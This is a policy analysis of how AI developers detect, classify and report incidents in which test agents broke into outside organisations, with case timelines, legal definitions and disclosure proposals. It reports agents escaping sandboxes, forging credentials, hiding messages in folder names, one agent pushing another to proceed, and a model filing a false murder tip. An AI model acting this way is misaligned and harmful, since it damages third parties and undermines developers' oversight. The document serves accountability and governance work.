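Cable and colleagues saw no evidence that these three attempts succeeded, and they linked only two of them to a group of agents that OpenAI has acknowledged as its own. Their findings therefore mostly add to the number of known attempts. But they saw only public scans, so they could not rule out successful attempts by other routes. A week later, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reported failed attempts to hack the US Department of Education and Library and Archives Canada, and again found no access to non-public information.

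According to Reuters' *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weakness 2 months before hack* (2026), another outsider, the independent researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, discovered that OpenAI's agents had hijacked two Hugging Face accounts and probed the site as early as 13 May. OpenAI's August report mentioned a stolen credential, but researchers thought the probing went further than the report described. Wiedermann-Moeller said that catching it in May could have prevented the July attack. Two people familiar with the matter also told Reuters that OpenAI's employees realised its agents were behind malicious activity at RubyGems, a software package repository, only after the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, looked into it.

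The Nightingale Collective kept finding activity outside the period its first report covered, according to Fortune (2026). Sydney Von Arx, a researcher at the group, told Reuters that it had credible evidence of agents on 23 previously unreported sites but had "no idea how much is out there" (Satter and Seetharaman).

OpenAI's own search is much larger. *Investigation into AI hacks costs OpenAI over half a million dollars* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the company is going through about 50 petabytes of records at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. OpenAI expects the review to take months, according to Mint's *OpenAI Warns of Rogue AI Agents Targeting Over 100 Organisations*. Three months would cost at least $45 million. New York's maximum fine for a first failure to report an incident is $1 million, which would cover about two days of the search.

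The review is still adding cases. In early October OpenAI revealed that its agents had entered a New South Wales government website in June and reached non-public data on bushfires. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026), which relies on the Guardian, says that OpenAI discovered this only on 29 September, so detection took about three months or more. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about its agents' activity, but not all of these cases were necessarily break-ins. In The News' *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe*, the company says it notifies organisations of possible security flaws even when it is unclear whether the information was meant to be public.

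Detection can be much faster when somebody watches a test closely. OpenAI wrote that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, noticed unusual data transfers in one of its own evaluations on 28 July and contained the activity within about an hour. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) reports that agents in the institute's tests took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or 8%. Anthropic's July review found break-ins in 6 of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. Most of this gap is probably because the institute deliberately gave its agents internet access and counted every unsanctioned action, including ones much less serious than a break-in. Readers can learn little from a low count unless the company also explains what it looked for.

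Comparing two independent searches could help estimate how many organisations an incident affected, including those neither search found. Biologists estimate animal populations this way, by marking the animals they catch and checking how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. If OpenAI found 100 affected organisations, outsiders independently found 20, and 5 were on both lists, the estimated total would be 100 × 20 / 5, or 400. The estimate would be too low if both searches tended to find the same conspicuous cases. Outsiders can't do this calculation from the press reports on OpenAI's review, which give a total but no list.

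Totals also depend on what people count as one incident. The TechRadar article counted more than 80 cases of unauthorised actions by agents, whereas four developers had disclosed about 30 between July and October. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether a recurring failure should count as one incident or many.

### When state law requires a report

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident identically, according to Arnold and Llerena. Any one of four events qualifies:

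1. Somebody accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) without permission, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

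California's statute defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The term covers only certain kinds of conduct, including a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model evading the control of its developer or user.

The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so the first and third categories do not apply, and its known damage was far below the threshold in the second. OpenAI had arguably lost control of its agents for days, but the law does not require a report of lost control unless someone is injured. Only the fourth category could apply, and all of its conditions must be met.

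It is unclear whether the agents used deceptive techniques against OpenAI. Arnold and Llerena thought in July that the agents might have, since they got around restrictions and tried to finish the test with stolen information. But they may simply have used every means available, and outsiders did not yet know whether the agents had tried to hide their actions.

The records OpenAI published in August are consistent with both readings. Agents forged administrator credentials, which deceived OpenAI's software, though not necessarily its staff. OpenAI also reported that after its staff rebuilt Artifactory, agents passed messages to each other in folder names. This looks like concealment, but the agents may have used folder names only because that channel still worked. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one agent described the attack on Hugging Face as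 "arguably unauthorized" in its recorded reasoning. This does not settle whether the agent was being deceptive, because an agent can knowingly break a rule without deceiving whoever set it.

The exception for evaluations probably does not apply. OpenAI used ExploitGym to elicit attacks on software inside a sandbox, and Arnold and Llerena saw no sign that the company had planned for an attack on a real business. A lawyer for OpenAI could reply that the company switched off the filters to see the models' full offensive abilities. That reply would not apply to the failed attack on Artifactory on 8 May, which happened during training on a spreadsheet task.

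Arnold and Llerena consider a material increase in catastrophic risk the hardest condition to meet, because an incident with limited financial damage and no injuries falls far short of 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. There is also a reasonable case that the attack met this condition, since it involved two kinds of conduct in California's definition, and OpenAI itself called it a "warning shot" that showed capable agents could take dangerous actions no human had directed. The statute does not specify how large an increase in risk is material, or what baseline to measure it against.

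Arnold and Llerena concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report. They also object that a developer may need to investigate an incident before it can tell whether the conditions hold, even though reporting is meant to bring out that kind of information. They would require reports of events likely to change how the government or the public understands the risks, for example because they were unexpected, revealed advanced abilities in biology or hacking, or exposed a failure of safety or security. The Hugging Face attack would clearly meet this standard.

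### The federal and European definitions

The federal definition of a control incident is much broader, and the attack clearly meets it. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) counts any significant breach of an agent's "explicit or implicit" limits, even if it causes no harm, involves no deception and stays entirely inside the company. The breach need not involve hacking, as the examples include unauthorised financial transactions and control of physical machinery.

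The guidance is voluntary, but National Law Review expects the guidance's practices to become a benchmark for judging whether a company behaved reasonably, and its definitions to influence contracts, insurance and lawsuits.

The agencies' exclusion of actions directed by an attacker also covers models with an intentional backdoor. The exclusion makes sense for diagnosis, because a company needs different repairs if its agent obeyed an attacker than if it broke the rules unprompted. But the victim suffers the same damage either way, and a TechRadar article calls the exclusion a blind spot. NIST may partly fill this gap. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST is considering guidance on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and possibly a second part on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions.

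The exclusion could also cause problems when agents take orders from each other. During the Hugging Face attack, one agent recognised that it should not run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. If the second agent counts as an "adversarial source", the first was following an adversarial source's instructions, so its part in the attack falls outside the definition. The agencies probably did not intend this, but a company that wanted a narrower definition could argue for this reading.

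The EU's AI Act, as quoted by Sidhu and colleagues, defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition doesn't cover near-misses. The Act also exempts testing before a model reaches the market, which arguably excludes the unreleased model that did most of the work in July.

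On a plain reading, the three approaches would treat the same events quite differently:

| Event | California, New York and Illinois | US federal guidance | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent tries to escape its sandbox and fails (OpenAI, 8 May) | Probably not reportable | Near-miss | Not a serious incident |
| Agents on test break into another company (Hugging Face, July) | Unclear | Control incident | Probably not a serious incident |
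| An agent obeys a hidden malicious command and leaks personal data | Probably not reportable | Not a control incident | Possibly a serious incident, through fundamental rights |
| A chatbot on the market gives wrong medical advice and a patient dies | Probably not reportable | Not a control incident | Serious incident, if the system falls under the Act's reporting duty |

### How broad the definition should be

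A narrow definition of an incident misses warnings. The failed attempt of 8 May, the internet access that a team at OpenAI noticed in late May and the alert of 27 June all came before the attack on Hugging Face, but a rule based on serious harm would not have required anyone to report any of them. Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk industries monitor near-misses systematically, whereas the AI industry has no widely adopted system for doing so.

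A broad definition of an incident can produce far more false alarms than real warnings. Suppose a monitor catches all six runs in which Anthropic's models broke into real organisations, but also flags one in every thousand harmless runs. Out of 141,006 runs, it would flag about 147, of which 141 would be harmless. If the developer had to report every flagged run, about 96% of its reports would be false alarms.

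Heavy penalties for failing to report can make serious incidents harder to identify. In *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011), Előd Takáts modelled banks that face fines for failing to report suspicious transactions. If the fines are too high, banks report so many transactions that the authorities struggle to pick out the serious ones. A penalty large enough to outweigh an AI company's reasons for staying silent could have the same effect if the definition of an incident is vague.

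Compliance cost is a weaker objection to the reports themselves. Arnold and Llerena note that existing state laws require little more than a date and a brief summary. Searching for incidents is more expensive, and few smaller developers could afford a review like OpenAI's. Continuous monitoring should cost less than going back through 50 petabytes of old records, although it needs staff to check the alerts.

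Arnold and Llerena suggest pairing a broad definition with brief reports and keeping the narrow categories for more demanding disclosures. They also suggest periodic reporting for less urgent events, and letting companies submit anonymous, combined figures. This would reduce paperwork and the damage that reporting does to a company's reputation. Combined figures could not replace notifying victims, who may need to know which password to change.

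This looks better than the current state definition, but it's unclear how much it would have helped in 2026. Outsiders don't know how many other alerts OpenAI's staff were handling in May and June, so they can't tell how much the important ones stood out, or whether a government office would have missed them too.

### Signs of self-serving classification

A company can choose a convenient label for an event before anyone has examined the records. For example, it can call a break-in a test artefact or blame it on a partner's misconfiguration. Responders need a working theory, so an early label does not prove bad faith, but the company should revise it if the evidence changes.

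A true explanation can be incomplete. TechRadar's author writes that Anthropic mainly blamed its incidents on operational failures and the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. The test machines did have internet access, although the models had been told they had none. This explains how the models could reach real companies, but not why one carried on after recognising a real target. Lemieux and Abouzeid report that Anthropic also described the models' own conduct, with terms such as "recklessness" and "biased reasoning" (interpreting evidence selectively to justify continuing). A company that mentioned only the faulty setup would deserve more suspicion.

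Another sign is a confident claim about severity before the search is finished. Quartz (2026) reported in July that OpenAI had found no other activity as severe or as large in scale as the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI acknowledged in its updated statement that its review was not complete, and the claim may still be true. But by early October the company had notified more than 100 organisations. Such a claim is weak evidence unless the company also discloses how much it has searched.

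Classification can also go wrong without any public statement. On 5 July OpenAI's responders found an administrator-level compromise of Artifactory and repaired the software. OpenAI had the most to gain from a label that treated the problem as already fixed, though there is no evidence in the record that the responders chose their description for convenience. Their description was accurate, but it did not lead the people in charge to ask why the agents were attacking OpenAI's systems and exchanging messages, and the tests resumed on 7 July.

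Lemieux and Abouzeid recommend identifying whose rule an agent broke and who is judging the breach. A developer may find a breach acceptable when the affected party does not. Google did not publish its incidents because it judged that Gemini's safety mechanisms had stopped the model. The companies whose systems Gemini entered might have judged differently.

NIST, NSA and CISA advise companies to set criteria and severity scores before an incident, which makes it harder for a company to choose a definition to fit the event. But the agencies have left a common scoring system for future work, so for now each company has to write its own and can write one that suits its interests. If a company publishes its criteria in advance, outsiders can at least see whether it changes them after an incident.

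## Notifying victims and authorities in time

After a company recognises an incident, it still has to tell the people affected, who often don't know that anything has happened. In August 2026, OpenAI discovered that one of its models had broken into an Australian government website, and it took at least four weeks to tell those affected.

### The Medicare portal

In June, OpenAI asked an experimental model to find how much the Australian government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. OpenAI intended the model to use published statistics, but the model had trouble finding them, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), which reproduces much of the company's own account. On 18 June the model turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and found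 a way to run commands on the server without a password. It read internal files and wrote some of its own. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached anyone's medical records.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* arranges into a timeline almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages about the case, which a minister released in November. OpenAI's security team found the break-in while reviewing old test runs after the attack on Hugging Face, and had documented it by 12 August. At 2:42 am on 10 September, Australian time, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff checked that inbox once a day and read the email on the afternoon of Friday 11 September. On Tuesday 15 September they confirmed the flaw, told the Australian Signals Directorate (the country's digital intelligence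 agency) and took the portal offline. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's office learned of the breach on 19 September, and he told the public a few days later.

OpenAI had an obvious opportunity to tell the Australian government sooner when its chief executive, Sam Altman, met the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, in person on 1 September. The break-in did not come up, according to Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, a Romanian report based on Guardian Australia. By then OpenAI's security team had known about it for at least 20 days. There is no public evidence that Altman knew too. Either he knew and did not tell a minister whose government had been broken into, or OpenAI had failed to inform him before a meeting for which he needed to know.

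Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, explained the delay to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026), he said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to the affected parties, and had since learned that it is better to inform them even with partial information. He also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the break-in without the email. Cumhuriyet's *OpenAI, Avustralya'da kırılan güveni yeniden kazanmak için çalışacak*, a Turkish report that draws on the Guardian, adds that OpenAI had treated the matter as technical and that Kwon accepted the company should have contacted officials directly.

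The email's wording fits that account. OpenAI wrote that it was reporting a "security vulnerability", which is how outside researchers usually report bugs, and a public inbox for security tips is a normal place to send such a report. Services Australia's staff also handled it as a routine bug report, rating the impact as low and briefing the minister's advisers only after a week. Calling it a vulnerability also suited OpenAI, because the term drew attention to the flaw in the agency's server and away from the model that had exploited it. But OpenAI did disclose in the email that the model had read internal files and created a test file, so it was not hiding the break-in.

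After four weeks of checking, OpenAI still did not give Services Australia reliable facts. In the email, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords and keys. In the statement that IT-Online reproduces, published later in September, OpenAI listed credentials among what the model had retrieved. The review may have found more by then, or the two documents may use the word differently. Credentials are what a victim most urgently needs to change, so a short warning in August to change them as a precaution would have been more useful than a reassurance in September that OpenAI then contradicted.

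### A false murder tip and 20 visa applications

Anthropic disclosed two cases in October that also came from tests on real websites. In one, the company had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On 18 July the model reached PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a Philadelphia police site, and filled in the tip form for an unsolved killing. It claimed to remember seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page, and left the name and contact fields blank. According to Reporter.gr's *Μοντέλο της Anthropic εκτροχιάστηκε και υπέβαλε ψευδή πληροφορία για ανεξιχνίαστη δολοφονία*, a Greek report on the company's post, Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not explicitly forbidden submitting forms.

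An AI model submitted a false homicide tip, but a spam filter caught it and no investigator saw it. Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, told the police on 7 October and met them the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026). The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable.

In the other case, a model had to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The department processed none of them and said that nobody had compromised its systems. Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each government agency involved in its cases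 (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website*), but the press accounts don't give the dates when it discovered the applications or told the State Department. Without those dates, it is unclear whether Anthropic knew about the May applications at the time and failed to prevent a repeat in August, or whether its monitoring failed and it found all of them only in the autumn.

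| Case | When it happened | When the developer found it | When it told the affected party | Detection delay | Notification delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 7–9 days | Less than a day |
| Break-ins at three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | 23–24 July | 27 July (reached two of the three) | Up to about 16 weeks | 3–4 days |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | At most 55 days | At least 29 days |
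| Philadelphia tip (Anthropic) | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 72 days | 9 days |
| Visa applications (Anthropic) | May and August | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Some of the Medicare dates are in US time and others in Australian time, so those intervals could be off by a day.

Press reports usually give only the total delay, such as the 84 days in Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. About two-thirds of that was detection delay. Requiring OpenAI to tell Services Australia within 72 hours of discovering the break-in would have cut the total to 58 days. Detecting the break-in within a day, but taking just as long to send the email, would have cut it to about 30 days. For the Philadelphia tip, the same two changes would have cut the total from 81 days to 75 and 10 days respectively. Faster detection would have helped more in both cases,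 but a company can shorten its notification delay much more easily, since sending an email takes almost no effort.

OpenAI told Hugging Face within a day but took at least 29 days to tell Services Australia. Self-interest would explain the difference, because Hugging Face was already investigating and Services Australia had noticed nothing. Another possible explanation is that OpenAI's review was turning up many cases at once, and an old break-in with no sign of continuing harm seemed less urgent. To its credit, OpenAI did eventually report a break-in that Services Australia would probably have missed. But outsiders were also finding traces of OpenAI's agents, so the company couldn't be sure the case would stay hidden.

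### Reasons to wait and reasons to speak early

A company that warns people too readily will raise false alarms, especially in a review of billions of test and training runs like OpenAI's, but a victim would want the threshold for a warning to be low. Suppose it costs an organisation $20,000 to investigate a warning, and a prompt warning saves it $2 million if the break-in is real. On average, the organisation gains from the warning if the chance of a real break-in is above $20,000 / $2 million, or 1%. A developer that waits until it is nearly certain therefore demands much more evidence than the victim would want. The threshold is higher when less is at stake, and would be 50% if a warning could save only $40,000.

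The developer pays neither the $20,000 nor the $2 million, but a mistaken warning embarrasses it and a correct one may lead to a lawsuit.

Another traditional reason for waiting is that a warning may tip off the attacker, whom police sometimes want to watch before anyone reacts. This reason is weaker in a control incident because the intruder is the developer's own agent, which the developer can usually shut down. The risk that other attackers will learn of an unrepaired flaw does not justify withholding a confidential warning from the only people who can repair it. Services Australia took the portal offline about a week before the prime minister spoke publicly.

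First accounts are also often wrong, as OpenAI's early explanation of the Hugging Face attack was, and they can mislead the victim. Even an accurate account carries legal risk because, as Hoefer points out, a candid report of what failed and what engineers knew could be as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent the next incident. Both are reasons to include little speculation about causes in an early warning.

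Victims who are notified early can change credentials, fix the flaw before somebody else exploits it, and save evidence such as logs. According to TechRadar, 90 days is a typical period for organisations to keep logs. If Services Australia kept its logs for 90 days, those from 18 June would have expired on 16 September, only a day after its staff confirmed the flaw. Staff were still reviewing logs on 18 September, so at least some evidently survived.

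The victim's logs can also help the developer, so a company that delays notification until it has the facts may be missing information the victim already has. On 20 July, OpenAI and Hugging Face established within a day what neither had worked out alone.

### A short notice first and a full account later

Most of these reasons conflict only if the company must report everything at once. In a two-stage report, it sends a brief notice first and a full account later. The notice would identify the affected system, when the event happened and, if known, how the system was breached. It would ask the recipient to keep its logs and change any exposed credentials, and give the name and phone number of someone who can answer questions. It would leave out motives, causes and judgements of severity. OpenAI probably could have written such a notice by 12 August, when it documented the Medicare break-in.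 The full account could have followed in September, and Services Australia could have helped correct it.

Europe already uses staged reports for ordinary cybersecurity and privacy incidents. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, gives organisations 72 hours to tell regulators about a breach of personal data and lets them supply the details in phases. Under the EU's NIS2 cybersecurity directive, operators of essential services send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report about a month later. New York regulators will accept amended reports as more information becomes available, according to National Law Review (2026), so a developer there will not need complete facts before filing.

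OpenAI adopted part of this approach for public disclosure on 16 September. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and cases needing a minor investigation within 12, but it set no timetable for complex ones. Tom's Hardware reported that cases affecting a third party go on the slow track, with an initial notice as soon as possible, so incidents with outside victims have the loosest schedule. In October, Kwon told the Australian inquiry that OpenAI would now notify affected parties of breaches immediately and give them regular updates, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). This promise would largely solve the problem if OpenAI keeps it.

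A two-stage report can fail if the company sends the notice and then loses interest in the full account, so the second stage needs its own deadline. The notice also has to reach somebody who can act on it. Services Australia took the portal offline more than five days after receiving the email, and a telephone call to the Australian Signals Directorate might have shortened the delay. Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible, admitted that the agency could manage the inbox better.

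### What the legal deadlines would have required

*Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) explains that no single US federal law has a general requirement for AI developers to report dangerous behaviour by their models. The main deadlines come from state laws, the rules for listed companies and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Developers can voluntarily sign the EU code to show that they comply with the AI Act, and OpenAI and Anthropic both signed it in 2025.

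| Rule | Deadline | When the clock starts | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days | The developer discovers a critical safety incident | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | 72 hours | The developer determines that a critical safety incident occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
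| Both state laws, if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | The developer discovers the danger | A suitable authority, such as the police |
| EU code of practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The developer learns that its model was involved | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
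| US rules for listed companies | 4 business days | The company determines that a cybersecurity incident is material to investors | The public |

The EU code also requires a developer to send updates at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

When the reporting period starts can matter as much as how long it lasts. A listed company's four days begin only once it decides that the incident is material. Deciding slowly therefore postpones the deadline, although the rules forbid unreasonable delay. New York's wording is harder to exploit because the period can start before the investigation is over, but it may still be unclear whose knowledge starts it. In June, on-call staff at OpenAI saw alerts, and weeks later the company's leaders still had not grasped their importance.

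If these deadlines had applied to the Medicare break-in and the clock had started on 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report by 15 August in New York, by 17 August under the EU's five-day tier and by 27 August in California. All three dates fall before Altman's meeting with Marles. For the Philadelphia tip, Anthropic's notice on 7 October would have come six days before California's deadline and six days after New York's.

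The deadlines probably covered none of the three cases, and New York's law was not yet in force. The state deadlines, including the 24-hour one, apply only to critical safety incidents. These cases involved no injuries or large-scale damage, so the only category that could apply is a model deceiving its developer. The Medicare model got around an agency's restrictions, and Claude gave false information to the police, but there is no public sign that either model deceived its developer. The EU code's five-day deadline seems to fit the Medicare case better, but OpenAI could argue that the code did not apply to an unreleased model that broke into a server outside the EU.

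The attack on Hugging Face is the incident most likely to be covered by state law, though even that is unclear. If it was a critical safety incident, California's deadline for reporting it was 4 August. OpenAI had told the public about the attack two weeks earlier, so it could easily have filed a report in time.

None of these deadlines applies to notifying the victim. A report about the Medicare break-in would have gone to an office in Sacramento, New York or Brussels, which might not have passed it on to the Australian government. All 50 US states have laws on notifying people whose personal data has been exposed, but OpenAI found no evidence that its model had reached any personal records. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to the Australian parliament that notification was at their discretion, according to Reuters, and Australia now plans to make reporting mandatory.

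### The ten federal practices

The closest thing the United States has to a rule on telling victims is the voluntary federal guidance of 16 October, which contains ten practices grouped by the stages of an incident. About a week earlier, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force had said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, according to Hoefer. It had also begun to design a process for reporting incidents to federal officials.

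To prepare for incidents, NIST, NSA and CISA advise developers to give agents only the access they need, route any internet traffic through a monitored gateway and build ways to stop agents quickly. Developers should also run drills and set up a channel for outsiders to report incidents. Such a channel might have helped Hugging Face, which had the address of OpenAI's Artifactory service in its logs but did not know whose it was.

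Practices three and four cover detection. Developers should monitor the model, the software around it and the network, and keep agents from interfering with the monitors. Developers can also plant canaries, which are decoys that raise an alarm when an agent touches something outside its limits. Practices five and six are to preserve evidence, shut down the agents involved, pause similar ones and revoke the credentials they used. The seventh is to check that containment works before restarting.

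Under practice eight, as summarized by National Law Review, developers should notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised or exploited, including third parties that were not the final target. This would cover a service that agents used only to reach another system. Developers should also share timelines and transcripts with the victims' own responders, which is much more than the few paragraphs OpenAI sent to Services Australia.

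Notification also matters for practice six, because a developer can revoke only the credentials it controls. The TechRadar article points out that victims have to revoke their own access tokens and search their own systems for anything an agent left behind, which they can't do unless somebody tells them about the incident. It criticises the agencies for writing mainly for the companies that train and test agents, and advises other organisations to make themselves easy to contact and to put notification terms in their contracts with AI suppliers. Such terms would not have helped Services Australia or the Philadelphia police, who were not taking part in the tests that affected them.

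Practice nine is for developers to meet their legal reporting duties first, and then voluntarily share details of control incidents and near-misses with NIST and the National Security Agency. These reports should focus on what the agent did without permission and why, not only on which computers it got into. This is useful in cases like the visa applications, where nobody's computer was compromised, so a conventional cybersecurity report would have had little to describe. Practice ten is to inform the public early.

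Lawyers may make developers less willing to follow practice eight. National Law Review notes that the guidance does not address legal privilege, which keeps some communications with lawyers out of court. The publication advises companies to preserve privilege by running investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate. Giving transcripts and analysis to a victim's responders could weaken privilege, so a cautious lawyer may recommend sharing as little as possible. A company could reduce the problem by separating the factual records a victim needs from its own analysis of who was at fault.

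### Uber and the crime of concealment

In November 2016, two hackers told Joe Sullivan, Uber's chief security officer, that they had stolen company data. The data covered about 57 million passengers and drivers and included about 600,000 drivers' licence numbers. Ten days earlier, Sullivan had testified under oath to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which was investigating Uber's security after a previous breach. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 through its bug bounty programme, which rewards researchers who report flaws, and had them sign agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. The FTC and the people affected learned of the breach a year later, when Uber's new management disclosed it. In the meantime, the same hackers had broken into another company.

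Uber paid $148 million in 2018 to settle claims by all 50 states and the District of Columbia. In 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of misprision of a felony, which means knowing about a serious crime and actively concealing it. Prosecutors asked for 15 months in prison, but the judge sentenced him to three years' probation. On appeal, Sullivan argued that the agreements had authorised the hackers' access after the fact, so there was no felony to conceal. In March 2025 the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals rejected this argument and upheld both convictions in *United States v. Sullivan*.

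Uber's settlement was 148 times New York's maximum fine for a first violation. Part of the settlement was for the breach itself, but concealing an incident can still cost a company much more than the fines in AI laws. Sullivan's conviction also gives managers a personal reason not to hide an incident, even if they expect to leave the company before anyone finds out.

The Medicare case looks different from Uber's. OpenAI was slow to tell the victim, but it did so itself, and there is no evidence that it paid anyone to keep quiet or falsified a record. Sullivan's convictions depended on active concealment, so silence alone would probably not have been enough to convict him. Misprision would also be a difficult charge after a control incident, because an AI agent is not a person who can commit a felony. Prosecutors would first have to show that somebody at the company had committed one. Merken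 and Scarcella think the Justice Department could argue that someone did so by recklessly allowing the agent's conduct. Obstruction is a more realistic risk. The statute used against Sullivan also covers inquiries by congressional committees, so a manager who hid further incidents from such an inquiry could face prosecution even if no law had required the company to report them.

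## Deciding what the public is told

Once a company has warned the affected parties, it has to decide how much to tell everyone else. Users need a few practical facts, while researchers need enough evidence to judge the incident's cause and severity. Some of that evidence would also help attackers, such as the details of an unfixed flaw.

### Different layers for different readers

One way to serve all these readers is layered disclosure, in which a company gives each audience the information it can use. For the attack on Hugging Face, the layers could have looked like this:

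| Audience | What it needs | In the Hugging Face case |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Status, scope and the date of the next update | OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face; OpenAI has stopped them but has searched only part of its records; next update on 28 July |
| Affected parties and users | What the agents reached and what to change | Replace access tokens |
| Independent evaluators | Evidence about cause and severity | Logs, prompts, transcripts and the history of alerts |
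| Whoever must fix the flaw | Details of the exploit | The Artifactory flaw, for JFrog only until it releases a fix |

The date of the next update is easy to leave out, but without it readers can't tell whether a company is still investigating or has stopped talking. In Dye's theory, companies can get away with silence because outsiders don't know whether there is anything to disclose. Promising a date makes this harder, and a company with nothing new to report by then can say so in one sentence.

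OpenAI provided something like the third layer in August. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) described what they found during six days on OpenAI's premises. They stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. Readers who couldn't see the transcripts therefore had an outside assessment of how much was missing.

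For the fourth layer, OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* covers flaws that OpenAI finds in other people's software. It restricts who inside OpenAI can see the reports. In some circumstances, it also lets OpenAI tell public bodies such as CISA about a flaw without the software maker's consent, which is useful because the software maker may also prefer silence.

### A test for withholding

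A company can misuse layered disclosure by moving an embarrassing fact into a restricted layer. To make this harder, whoever withholds information could record the specific harm, other than embarrassment, that publishing it would cause, along with the name of the person who made the decision and the date they will review it.

The Artifactory flaw passes this test easily. Attackers could have used the details against other companies running the software, OpenAI's head of security could have signed the decision, and the review date could have been the day JFrog released a fix.

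The prompt that OpenAI gave its agents, which it had still not published in late August, is a harder case. The company may have withheld it because somebody might be able to use it to provoke the same behaviour in another model. If so, a written record of that reason would let an evaluator check whether it was sound.

Security concerns probably don't justify withholding a simple count of earlier incidents, since the number alone wouldn't help an attacker. In a letter to OpenAI, Representative Casar's office complained that the company had acknowledged "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" in a footnote but declined to describe or count them. OpenAI may not have had a reliable count while its review was still running, but it could have given one labelled as provisional.

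The test works only if someone outside the company can see the list of reasons. Otherwise the company can write "security" beside every entry and keep postponing the review.

### Would the public panic?

Managers and officials may argue that telling the public would cause panic. In *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites in misbehavior disclosure*, published by WVIA, the Associated Press wrote that the Hugging Face attack stirred "widespread panic in the industry and beyond". But the reactions on record are disclosures by rival companies, letters from politicians and calls for a slowdown. These reactions show alarm rather than what disaster researchers call panic, which is frantic flight without regard for others.

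Panic of that kind is rare even in physical danger. In 2002, the sociologist Lee Clarke reviewed five decades of research on floods, earthquakes and other disasters and concluded that people seldom lose control. John Drury, Chris Cocking and Steve Reicher studied survivors of the 2005 London bombings and found many accounts of strangers helping each other and very few of selfish behaviour.

An AI incident is harder to see than a fire or a bomb, so the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania may be a closer comparison. The governor advised pregnant women and young children within five miles, about 3,400 people, to leave. Roughly 144,000 people left, mostly in an orderly way. Many later told researchers that the information about the accident had been confusing, and the plant's owner and public officials had contradicted each other. This is only one case, and a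 franker account might also have sent people away, but it gives more reason to worry about vague and conflicting statements than about clear ones.

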